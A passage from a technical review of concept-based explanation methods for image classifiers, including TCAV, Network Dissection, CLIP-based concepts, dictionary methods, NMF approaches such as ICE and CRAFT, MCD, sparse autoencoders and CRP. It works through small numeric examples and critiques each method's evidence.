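In the three-number example, the sensitivity to the ears direction is 1.3, its dot product with the class weights. If we cut the network just before its final layer, the gradient equals the class weights for every image. Every photograph, even one of an empty lawn, then has a sensitivity of 1.3, and the TCAV score is 100%. At an earlier layer the sensitivity can vary between images, but it still measures how adding more of the concept would change the class score, rather than how much the concept contributed to it. TCAV therefore suits questions about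 a class better than questions about one prediction.

### Matching units to annotated masks

Network Dissection, published by David Bau and colleagues in 2017, starts from a single unit of the network, such as one of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's last grid, and looks for a name for it. It needs images in which people have outlined the concepts. The method marks the areas where the unit is most active and compares them with the outlines of each concept:

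IoU = (area in both) / (area in at least one).

IoU stands for intersection over union. If the active areas cover 1,000 pixels, the areas outlined as "horse" cover 3,000, and they share 500, the IoU is 500/3,500, or 0.14. The unit is named after the best-scoring concept if its score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. The name doesn't show how much the unit contributed to a prediction.

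The outlines usually come from Broden, a collection that combines four older datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, colours and textures.

### One classifier, two probe datasets

The labelled images that supply the concepts are called the probe dataset, and they are rarely the images the classifier was trained on. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They explained one ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, first with ADE20k (19,733 images) and then with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of the Broden dataset.

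Their simplest method was a regression that predicts the classifier's label from the concepts people had marked in each image, with a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. For some scenes the two explanations had little in common:

| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
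| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

A regression can only choose among concepts that its photographs contain, so its explanations were bound to differ somewhat between datasets. Methods that look inside the network also gave different results. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the dataset. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. The researchers checked whether such units responded to both concepts, but the score for the other dataset's concept was usually below the 0.04 threshold.

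For TCAV, two vectors were fitted for each of 32 concepts, one per dataset. The cosine between the two vectors averaged 0.078, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Within their own dataset, most of the vectors still separated images with the concept from images without it, with an average score of more than 85%, where guessing would score 50%.

The cosine is low partly because activations are correlated, so many directions can separate the same two sets of photographs. The one the linear classifier learns depends on what else differs between the sets, and TCAV's result depends on that direction. Suppose a second set of photographs gave the ears vector (0, 0.6, −0.8) instead of (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its cosine with the first is 0.48, far above the average in the study, but its sensitivity is −0.5 instead of 1.3. Floppy ears would then appear to count towards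 "golden retriever" with the first probe dataset and against it with the second.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' contents explain the differences. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, but acknowledge that few datasets have concept labels. They tested the effect on only one scene classifier, so its size may differ for other classifiers.

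### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining a prediction of "bedroom" by the concept "bed" suggests that the network detects beds and infers the room from them. This would be odd if beds were harder to recognise than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are harder to recognise than scenes by training linear classifiers to detect the Broden concepts from the activations of a ResNet-18. They scored both by average precision, which is high when the images that contain the concept or scene rank first, and adjusted it so that rare and common items were comparable. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. On a bird dataset, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

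They also used an existing method, which splits a prediction into concept vectors and a remainder, to find the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%. "Water park" (38.3%) was more reassuring, because roller coaster (73.0%), hot tub (59.1%) and playground (44.9%) were easier to learn.

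Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, although this alone does not make it correct. This is slightly too strong, because a network could combine weak evidence for a toilet, a shower and a countertop into strong evidence for a bathroom, making the bathroom easier to recognise than any of the objects. The comparison also favours the scenes, because an entire network was trained to recognise them, while the concepts were recognised by only a linear classifier using activations learned for another task. The result is a good reason to distrust "screen door" as an explanation of "bathroom", but it does not rule out "toilet".

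### How many concepts people can use

Network Dissection uses all 1,197 Broden concepts. In a study with 125 online participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how many concepts people could handle. Each participant saw ten images. For each image, those given concept explanations marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present. The interface used their answers to add up a score for each of four possible scenes, and participants then guessed the classifier's label. A comparison group saw example images for each scene instead of concept explanations.

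| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Correct label from people's answers | Median seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 |
| Example images | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 |

For the concept explanations, the third column shows the share of images for which the highest-scoring scene matched the classifier's label. The researchers had chosen images for which a perfect list of concepts always gives the right label, so participants' mistakes in spotting concepts led to the wrong label for more than a third of the images. Participants did only slightly better with concept explanations than with example images, which took less time.

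When asked to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 28% of participants preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32, and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers therefore recommend using at most 32. This limit reflects participants' preferences more than their ability, since the share of correct labels was about the same with 8 concepts as with 32. Participants also had little experience with machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

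### Concept vectors from text

Labelled images are expensive, and they limit the vocabulary to what someone has annotated. CLIP avoids both problems because it places images and phrases in the same vector space. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) make a concept vector by inserting a word into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a {}" and "a sketch of a {}", and averaging CLIP's vectors for those captions. They also subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector, because image and text vectors occupy separate regions of CLIP's space.

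The target classifier has its own activation space, in which CLIP's vectors mean nothing. A linear map connects the two. Its matrix W and constant vector d minimise the average over training images of

‖ W g(x) + d − CLIP(x) ‖²,

where CLIP(x) is CLIP's vector for the image. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine between the mapped activations and the concept vector. A second map, learned in the same way, leads back, so that the researchers can erase a concept in CLIP's space and let the classifier's own head label the result.

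Erasing a concept is less simple than subtracting it, because concept vectors overlap. Suppose "grass" is (1, 0), "ball" is (0.6, 0.8), and the image is (2, 1). The dot products are 2 for grass and 2 for ball. Subtracting the grass direction leaves (0, 1), which removes the grass but also cuts the ball from 2 to 0.8. The procedure that Canizales and colleagues propose finds the smallest change that sets grass to zero and leaves the ball where it was:

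r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t).

Here z is the image's vector, the columns of C are the concept vectors, G is CᵀC, G⁺ is its inverse (or the nearest equivalent if it has none), and t lists the desired dot products, in this case 0 and 2. The result is (0, 2.5).

An erased concept may still be present once the vector is mapped back to the classifier's space. To test this, the researchers trained a separate wheel detector on labelled images and applied it to pictures with wheels. Its average score was 0.92 for the original activations, 0.79 after they erased "wheels" through CLIP, and 0.84 after they erased "ears". This met their criterion, which only required the score to fall. But most of the wheel signal survived, and erasing the unrelated concept "ears" lowered the score more than half as much as erasing "wheels". A classifier that keeps its label after "wheels" is erased this way may therefore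 still be using the wheels.

### Minimal sets of concepts

TCAV measures sensitivity to each concept but doesn't show whether the prediction would stay the same without that concept. Canizales and colleagues define two kinds of explanation that show this. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the label when all others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label. A set is minimal if none of its smaller subsets has the same effect.

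Suppose a classifier needs fur and either ears or grass to answer "golden retriever". The abductive explanations are {fur, ears} and {fur, grass}, and the contrastive ones are {fur} and {ears, grass}. Every abductive set shares a concept with every contrastive set. Otherwise, erasing the contrastive set would change the label even though all the concepts in an abductive set, which are enough to keep the label, were still present. One of the search algorithms uses this relationship to find both kinds of explanation together. A single Shapley value for grass would not show that grass matters only when the ears are missing.

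Strictly, a set of concepts is sufficient only if the classifier keeps its label whichever other concepts are present. A vocabulary of 300 words gives far too many combinations to test, so the algorithms rely on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original label. They then need only one test, with every other concept erased. Canizales and colleagues checked this assumption by adding up to ten random concepts to abductive sets. The label stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, depending on the classifier and the group of images. For some classifiers and images, then, a set described as sufficient often fails when a few other concepts are restored.

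For contrastive sets, they prove that the definition does not need the assumption. But two of their three algorithms shrink a set by dropping one concept at a time, and without the assumption these algorithms can stop too early. Suppose erasing fur alone changes the label, and so does erasing fur, ears and grass together, but erasing any two of them does not. The algorithms will then keep all three.

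The experiments covered CLIP itself, a ResNet-18 and a VGG19, with ten classes of animals and vehicles and ten kinds of satellite image. For most groups of images with the same true and predicted label, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. Single images are harder to explain. In one setting the algorithms found an average of 548 abductive sets per image for cars that the ResNet-18 had classified correctly, and more than 10,000 for satellite images of lakes that the VGG19 had taken for pasture. Each set is a valid minimal explanation under the method's assumptions, and the definition provides no basis for choosing among them. Canizales and colleagues therefore count which sets recur across a group, but this describes the group's predictions rather than explaining a single one.

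### Finding the region for a word

A word without a location can be hard to check. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, add the location in four steps:

1. They average the target classifier's activations over the image at several layers and join the results into one long vector. A small network h learns to turn this vector into CLIP's vector for the same image.
2. The score of a concept is the dot product of h's output with CLIP's vector for the word.
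3. The gradient of this score gives each channel of a layer a weight, and the weighted sum of the channels' activation maps, with negative values set to zero, shows the concept's region.
4. To measure the concept's contribution, they mask the 20 channels that matter most to it, one by one, and record how far the probability of the class falls.

The classifier stays unchanged, and the last step measures the classifier's own output. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. "Yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and hiding the patches that CE-FAM marked as yellow corrected the label. This is useful evidence about one prediction, because changing the image changed the classifier's output as the explanation implied. The contribution score is harder to interpret, because a channel that matters to "yellow" may also respond to other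 things, and masking the channel removes those responses too.

Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the regions with Broden's outlines. They counted a region as a hit when its match with the outline was more than halfway between a random region's match and a perfect one. The two earlier methods, CLIP-Dissect and WWW, also use CLIP to match words to a ResNet-50's units, but they tie each word to individual channels.

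| Concept type | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 21.5% | 15.4% | 43.6% |
| Parts | 11.3% | 5.2% | 18.5% |
| Colours | 27.0% | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Materials | 19.8% | 6.3% | 25.5% |
| Average | 19.9% | 11.4% | 24.7% |

CE-FAM did best overall but still missed three times out of four, even though the evaluation allowed each method up to four regions and scored only the one closest to the outline. When only the first region counted, CE-FAM's average fell to 14.9%.

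### When CLIP's score misleads

CLIP compares one vector for the whole image with one vector for the phrase, so the score doesn't show where in the image the concept is. A high score for "ball" may come from the ball, or from a dog on a lawn if captions for such pictures often mention balls. Kuroki and Yamasaki observe that CLIP tends to follow the prominent features of an image and has trouble with finer concepts. Their results are consistent with this. CE-FAM's hit rate was 74.4% on a version of ImageNet where the concepts were the image labels, about three times its 24.7% average on Broden. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a stronger model of the same kind, raised the Broden average to 29.5%. The rest of the error may come from h, from the coarse activation maps, or from a classifier that never learned the concept.

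In the work on minimal sets, one of the five most widely shared explanations for photographs of ships was {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}, with a positive strength for all four. CLIP was both the classifier and the source of the concept vectors, so a poor map between two networks cannot explain why "sausage" appears. Canizales and colleagues treat such concepts as a sign that the classifier relies on irrelevant things. But CLIP's vector for "sausage" may overlap with its representation of something ships have, such as a long rounded shape. A positive strength is also weak evidence that a thing is present, because after the average is subtracted, an unrelated word will score slightly above zero on many images by chance.

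These results show that a text-derived concept can be misplaced or misnamed, but they don't measure how often CLIP gives a high score to an absent object. Anyone using such an explanation for a single photograph should at least check that the named object appears in the photograph.

### Dictionaries of image patterns

Labelled images and text both have to reach into the classifier's activations, which differ from network to network. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, avoid this by defining concepts as patterns of pixels. Their method, DictXAI, uses a dictionary of patterns called atoms, each the same size as the image. It writes the image x as a weighted sum of a few atoms d_j by choosing weights α_j that minimise

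½ ‖ Σ α_j d_j − x ‖² + λ Σ |α_j|.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, which is why the technique is called sparse coding. A larger λ gives fewer atoms and a rougher copy. The computation never involves the target classifier. (Sparse autoencoders do something similar, but with a trained network supplying the weights.)

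The copy of x is never perfect, and a classifier might label it differently from x. DictXAI therefore adds one more atom, the residual d_0, which is the difference between x and the copy. The sum then equals x exactly, so the classifier gives the same output for both.

The last step shares out that output among the atoms. One option is to subtract an atom's part of the image and record the change, f(x) − f(x − α_j d_j). Another starts from the relevance R_i of each pixel, which an existing heatmap method supplies, and divides it in proportion to what each atom contributes to the pixel's value:

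R_j = Σ_i (α_j d_ji / x_i) R_i,

where d_ji is the value of atom j at pixel i. The atoms' shares, including the residual's, add up to the pixels' total.

A three-pixel image illustrates the calculation. Let x = (4, 3, 1), let the dictionary contain (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let λ = 1. Because the atoms are at right angles, the penalty reduces each weight by λ, giving weights of 3 and 2. The copy is therefore (3, 2, 0) and the residual is (1, 1, 1). If the classifier's score is the first pixel plus five times the third, it equals 9, with relevance 4 for the first pixel and 5 for the third. The first atom supplies three quarters of the first pixel, so it receives a relevance of 3. The second atom receives none, and the residual receives the remaining 6.

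Schnake and colleagues built two dictionaries for MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They learned one from the images, and most of its 800 atoms look like pieces of pen strokes. The other consisted of about 10,000 Gabor filters, which are small striped patches with a specified angle, size and position. An explanation using Gabor filters can therefore show which angles and positions contributed to the answer "7". The learned atoms have no specified angle, size or position, but they reproduced the images with about half the error of the Gabor filters.

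### Comparing architectures, and the residual

Schnake and colleagues argue that the atoms allow direct comparisons between classifiers because the atoms belong to the image. A stripe at 45 degrees is the same for any two classifiers, but a direction in ResNet-50's 2,048 activations has no counterpart in a network with a different design. One could write an image in atoms once and compare the shares that each classifier assigns to them. The argument is sound, but none of the paper's experiments compares two architectures in this way.

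Such a comparison would show how the classifiers respond to the patterns, but not whether either of them computes with those patterns. The exact reconstruction is not evidence that they do, because it holds for any dictionary. Even if the atoms were random noise, the residual would make up the difference, so the sum would still equal x and the classifier's output would still match.

The residual can also account for much of the prediction. In the three-pixel example, it makes up only 3 of the image's 26 units of squared brightness, about 12%, but 6 of the 9 points of the score. This is because the classifier depends heavily on the third pixel, which no atom covers. The split also depends on λ, a setting unrelated to the classifier. With λ = 0.5, the residual's share falls to 5.5 points and the first atom's rises to 3.5. Schnake and colleagues report how accurately their dictionaries copy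 the images, but not the residual's share of the predictions, so a reader cannot tell how much of a prediction the named atoms explain.

### Removing a spurious cue

A stronger test is to act on the explanation and check whether the classifier's behaviour changes as expected. Schnake and colleagues added a watermark to every training image of the digit 6, so that small networks learned to recognise the watermark instead of the digit. They tried three watermarks: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying places, and a signature in the corner. They then removed the most suspicious atoms from the images, trained again, and tested the networks on images where the watermark was equally common for all digits.

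Removing the best number of atoms (2.8%, 5.8% and 1.0% of them) brought accuracy within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of networks trained on clean images. The best alternative was to remove the most relevant pixels, which took 7.5%, 9.6% and 5.7% of the pixels and left grey patches in the images. Methods based on fixed wave patterns distorted the digits, and on the stripe and the dotted line they did no better than leaving the watermark in.

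The experiment shows that a dictionary can separate a watermark from a digit more cleanly than pixels can. It is weaker evidence that the explanations found the problem, because the researchers supplied a mask of the watermark's location and ranked the atoms by how much of their relevance fell inside it. This simulates a person who already knows what is wrong. They also learned the dictionary from the contaminated images, where the watermark was a recurring pattern that an atom could capture. The paper also describes the second round of training inconsistently. In the main text, new networks are trained from scratch, while in the supplement, the original networks are trained further on cleaned images. Only training from scratch would support the claim that cleaning the data stops the shortcut from returning in future models.

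Their test on heart recordings comes closer to checking an explanation, because it tests a prediction about behaviour that the researchers had not built into the network. The network had learned to distinguish narrow from wide heartbeat waves, and DictXAI's scores suggested that it detected wide waves and output "narrow" whenever it found none. If so, noise that obscures the waves should push the output towards "narrow". Moderate noise did this, but extreme noise reversed the effect.

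It is uncertain whether this carries over to photographs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, while a typical input to ResNet-50 has about 150,000 values, and Schnake and colleagues expect the number of atoms needed to grow exponentially with input size. An atom is also a fixed pattern in a fixed place, which suits a watermark better than a golden retriever's fur, which looks different in every photograph. An explanation would have to represent the fur with many small stripes, and the reader would have to recognise them as fur.

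## Extracting concepts from the network's own activations

The target classifier's encoder may represent a golden retriever's fur more consistently than a dictionary of fixed pixel patterns can. If the encoder learned to detect long golden hair, it should produce similar activations wherever such hair appears. Methods that extract internal concepts search for these recurring activations. They don't require a list of concepts in advance, but someone has to interpret the concepts they find.

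### Collect, decompose, score, show

Most of these methods follow four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a set of images, often the images of one class, and record the activations.
2. Write each activation vector as a combination of a smaller number of components.
3. Score how much each component affects the classifier's output.
4. Show the images in which each component is strongest, and mark where it occurs in the image to be explained.

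An early example was ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019. It cut images into superpixels, enlarged each piece to the size the classifier expects, and clustered the pieces by their activations. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, object that the enlarged pieces look nothing like real photographs, may have distorted proportions, and no longer show how big the object was. Clustering also puts each piece in exactly one group, even if it shows both an ear and some grass. Later methods mostly use whole images or rectangular crops and allow several components to be present at once.

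### Non-negative parts that add up

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Their method, ICE, stacks the activation vectors from every location of every image into a matrix A, one vector per row. It then looks for two matrices S and P, with no negative entries, such that

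A = SP + E,

where the error E is as small as possible. Each row of P is a concept vector, and S records how strongly each concept is present at each location.

Suppose three locations have the activations (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1). The concept vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) reproduce all three exactly, because the third location is the sum of the other two. If the first shows fur and the second shows grass, the third probably shows some of each. Principal component analysis (PCA), another standard decomposition, could also represent this mixture, but it allows negative amounts, and a negative amount of grass is hard to picture.

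To explain a new photograph, ICE keeps P fixed, finds the strengths at each location and averages them. If the chosen layer is the last one before the averaging step, the logit for label k splits exactly into

z_k = Σ s_j (p_j · w_k) + e · w_k + b_k,

where s_j is the average strength of concept j, p_j is its vector, e is the average error, and w_k and b_k are the classifier's own weights and constant. Each concept gets one term, and a map of its strengths over the grid shows where it is. At an earlier layer the head is no longer linear, so ICE estimates each concept's weight from gradients averaged over many images. Those averages may be wrong for the image in question.

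Zhang and colleagues tested how well a ResNet-50's labels and scores are preserved when the error term is dropped, using 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved them best. NMF was slightly worse, by a margin that grew with the number of concepts, and clustering was worst. NMF therefore beat only clustering on fidelity, although the paper's abstract credits it with superior fidelity as well as interpretability. The reason to choose NMF is that people find its components easier to interpret.

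### Crops, sub-concepts and Sobol indices

CRAFT also uses NMF, but on the averaged activations of image crops. Fel and colleagues collect the images that the classifier assigns to a label, whether or not the label is right, because using only correct predictions could hide the classifier's biases and failures. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the concept vectors fixed and finds the non-negative strengths that best reproduce the image's activations.

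Fel and colleagues argue that ICE would treat grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This does not follow from ICE's formula, which uses the same concept vectors at every location, but it could still happen if the activations carry information about position.

The last layer may merge things that people would keep apart. CRAFT therefore lets the user take the 10% of crops in which a concept is strongest, record their activations at an earlier layer, and factorise again to get sub-concepts. To test whether this helps, the researchers showed people five crops, one of which came from a different concept of the same class, and asked them to find the odd one out. Machine-learning experts' success rate rose from 70.2% with concepts to 74.8% with sub-concepts, and laypeople's rose from 61.1% to 67.0%. Only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant.

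CRAFT scores importance with total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each concept's strength by a random number m_j, rebuilds the activations, and records the classifier's output Y. The index of concept j is

S_j = E[ Var(Y | all m except m_j) ] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every random number except m_j is held fixed. This includes variance from the concept's interactions with other concepts, which is useful at earlier layers.

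If the head is linear and the random numbers are independent and drawn from the same distribution, the index reduces to c_j² / Σ c_i², where c_j is the concept's contribution to the logit. Contributions of 4, −2 and 1 give indices of 76%, 19% and 5%. Squaring removes the sign, so the reader cannot tell that the second concept lowered the logit. For a single prediction at the last layer, the contributions themselves are more informative.

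CRAFT also maps each concept onto the image. Heatmap methods normally measure how the class score depends on the pixels, but they can also measure how a concept's strength depends on them. These strengths come from an optimisation rather than a formula, so CRAFT uses implicit differentiation to calculate how the solution changes when the pixels change slightly.

In the main user study, participants saw images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output for new images. Fel and colleagues reported three sessions per task, and the table gives their average:

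| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best heatmap method for the task | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT without concept maps | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT with concept maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT helped a great deal on the husky task, which involved a biased classifier, and the maps for individual images added almost ten points. On leaves, CRAFT was only about one point ahead of the best heatmap method, and on foxes, people did worse with it than with no explanation. Even so, these results are stronger evidence than a survey of which picture people prefer.

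### Completeness as the goal

NMF finds components that reproduce the activations. ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead learns concept vectors from which a small additional network can recover the correct labels. Its objective combines the accuracy-based completeness score defined earlier with terms that keep the concepts distinct.

ConceptSHAP then uses the Shapley value to divide the completeness among the concepts. In the earlier coin-flip example, three coins would each receive a third, although no coin is useful without the others.

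The concept scores show where each concept is present in an image. But completeness is an accuracy over many images, so a concept's share of completeness doesn't measure how much the concept contributed to a particular prediction. The additional network is another weakness, since Kumar and Ahuja found that such a network can recover most predictions even from random concept vectors.

### Subspaces and the remainder

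MCD (Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery) needs no additional network, because it takes its weights from the classifier's final layer. It also lets a concept be a subspace, meaning several directions and all their combinations. Fur, for example, might vary in colour and length and still be one concept.

MCD finds the subspaces by sparse subspace clustering. The algorithm writes each activation vector as a combination of a few others and groups vectors that help to reproduce one another. PCA then finds the main directions in each group. Finally, MCD adds a remainder, made up of every direction at right angles to all the concepts. Each activation vector φ now splits into one part φ_l per concept plus the remainder, and the contribution of each part to the logit is

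r_l = φ_l · w.

Together with the constant b, these contributions add up to the logit. (The split has to be unique for this to be meaningful. Vielhaben and colleagues assume only that no two concepts share a direction, which isn't quite enough. Three different lines in a plane meet that condition, yet a point in the plane can be divided among them in many ways.)

An example image has activations (2, 1, 1). The first axis is "fur", the second is "head", and the third belongs to no concept. The golden retriever weights are (1, 2, −1), the Labrador weights are (1, 1, 1), and neither label's score includes a constant.

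| Part | Activation | Contribution to "golden retriever" | Contribution to "Labrador" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Head | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Remainder | 1 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Logit | | 3 | 4 |

The classifier outputs "Labrador". An explanation that listed only fur and head would total 4 for "golden retriever" and 3 for "Labrador", so it would explain a label the classifier did not output. It would also hide the only evidence against "golden retriever". Including the remainder at least shows the reader that something unidentified determined the label.

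MCD measures completeness by how much of the weight vector the concepts cover:

η = 1 − |w_rest|² / |w|²,

where w_rest is the part of the weights in the remainder. For the golden retriever weights, this is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. So a completeness of 83% did not prevent the remainder from changing the winner. In their own comparisons, Vielhaben and colleagues chose enough concepts to reach only 0.5.

One example of such a split is for a photograph of a police van. The concepts appear to be windows with police markings, the markings alone, blue lights, a building and tyres. All five counted towards the label, the first two most strongly, while the remainder counted against it. MCD also draws two maps for each concept, one showing where it is present and the other showing where it raised or lowered the logit. The two maps are only moderately related, with an average correlation of 0.45 between the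 first map and the positive part of the second.

MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5 on ten ImageNet classes, while PCA needed 146.7. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that ICE needs 30 times as many concepts, but they tested ICE with PCA rather than with NMF, which Zhang and colleagues recommend. MCD's explanations have fewer concepts, but each concept contains an average of 44.2 directions, so they use roughly 210 directions in total, more than PCA needed. On a golden retriever, MCD did separate the head from the fur, while PCA put nearly all the relevance into one concept covering the dog.

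### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can provide far more concepts than the layer has activations, while using only a few of them for each image. It is a small network, trained on the activations of many images. One layer computes the concept strengths, and another rebuilds the activations:

s = ReLU(Va + c), â = Σ s_j d_j + d_0.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, V and c are learned numbers, each d_j is a concept vector of fixed length, and d_0 is a constant vector. Training minimises

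‖a − â‖² + λ Σ s_j.

As in sparse coding, the penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero. If the autoencoder works on the last layer, the explanation of one prediction has the same form as before:

z_k = Σ s_j (d_j · w_k) + d_0 · w_k + (a − â) · w_k + b_k.

An autoencoder might represent a ResNet-50's 2,048 activations with 16,000 concepts, of which 30 are active in a given photograph. With so many concepts, some can be specific, such as a wet muzzle. Because the autoencoder is trained on all classes at once, the same concept can appear in explanations of different labels, which makes the explanations easier to compare.

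As in DictXAI, the penalty also shrinks the remaining concept strengths, which moves part of each concept's contribution into the error term, (a − â) · w_k. Versions that keep a fixed number of the strongest concepts instead of penalising all of them avoid this shrinkage. But both versions are trained to reconstruct the activations accurately, without using the classifier's head.

### Single channels

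Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) skips the decomposition and treats each channel of the network as a concept. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, build it on an older heatmap method that starts with the logit and passes it back through the network layer by layer. In its basic form, each unit i receives

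R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of unit j in the next layer and z_ij is what unit i contributed to it. If three channels contributed 2, 2 and −1 to a logit of 3, they receive relevances of 2, 2 and −1. This is the same result as in the MCD example, with every axis now a concept and no remainder.

In practice there is still a remainder, because 2,048 contributions are too many to read. If an explanation shows the five most relevant channels, it should also show the sum of the other 2,043 contributions as the remainder.

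CRP locates a concept by keeping the relevance of one channel, setting the relevance of the rest of that layer to zero, and propagating what remains back to the pixels. It shows what the channel responds to with example images in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction, rather than those in which it was most active. The examples for the same channel can therefore differ between labels.

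For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap was brightest on the bird's head. CRP attributed the prediction to channels that the researchers named "red spot", "black eyes", "dots" (two channels) and "elongated dots and stripes". The dotted texture on the body mattered most. The "red spot" channel also responded to a red stripe in the tail, which a reader of the heatmap would probably have missed.

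A channel's activation is a poor guide to its importance. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two networks that analyse drone images of floods, by removing and restoring channels in order of estimated importance. Ranking channels by activation did only slightly better than a random order, while ranking them by relevance or gradient did clearly better. An explanation that lists the most active channels in an image may miss the ones that drove the prediction.

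### When a good reconstruction changes the prediction

NMF and sparse autoencoders both aim to reproduce activations, but a small reconstruction error can have a large effect on the logit, because the error measure weights all directions equally and the classifier doesn't. The earlier activations (2, 1, 1) give a logit of 3 with the weights (1, 2, −1). The reconstructions (2.5, 1, 1.5) and (2, 1.5, 0.5) both have a squared error of 0.5, but the first gives a logit of 3 and the second gives 4.5.

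Bhusal and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. When they replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions, the network recognised only 40% of the trains. Their method, FACE, adds a penalty for changing the prediction:

½ ‖A − SP‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q).

Here p contains the label probabilities from the original activations, and q contains those from their reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k), is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they differ more. FACE adjusts S and P in small steps, resets negative entries to zero, and leaves the classifier unchanged.

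A known result, Pinsker's inequality, limits how far the probabilities can differ:

Σ |p_k − q_k| ≤ √(2 KL).

If the classifier gives two labels 90% and 10%, and the reconstruction gives them 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.23. The absolute differences add up to 0.6, which is within the bound of 0.67. The bound covers only the prediction with all concepts present, so it doesn't limit the error when someone removes a concept to see what happens.

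Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE on ten ImageNet classes, five COCO classes and four attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with 25 concepts per class. The results for ResNet-34 were:

| Dataset | Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
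| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

Lower is better for the two errors, and higher is better for insertion and deletion, since deletion here is the area above the accuracy curve. Both tests change concept strengths rather than pixels. FACE had the lowest KL divergence and the best insertion and deletion scores on all three datasets, and again with a second network, MobileNetV2. ICE reproduced the activations best everywhere but changed the predictions most on ImageNet and CelebA, which supports the paper's main argument.

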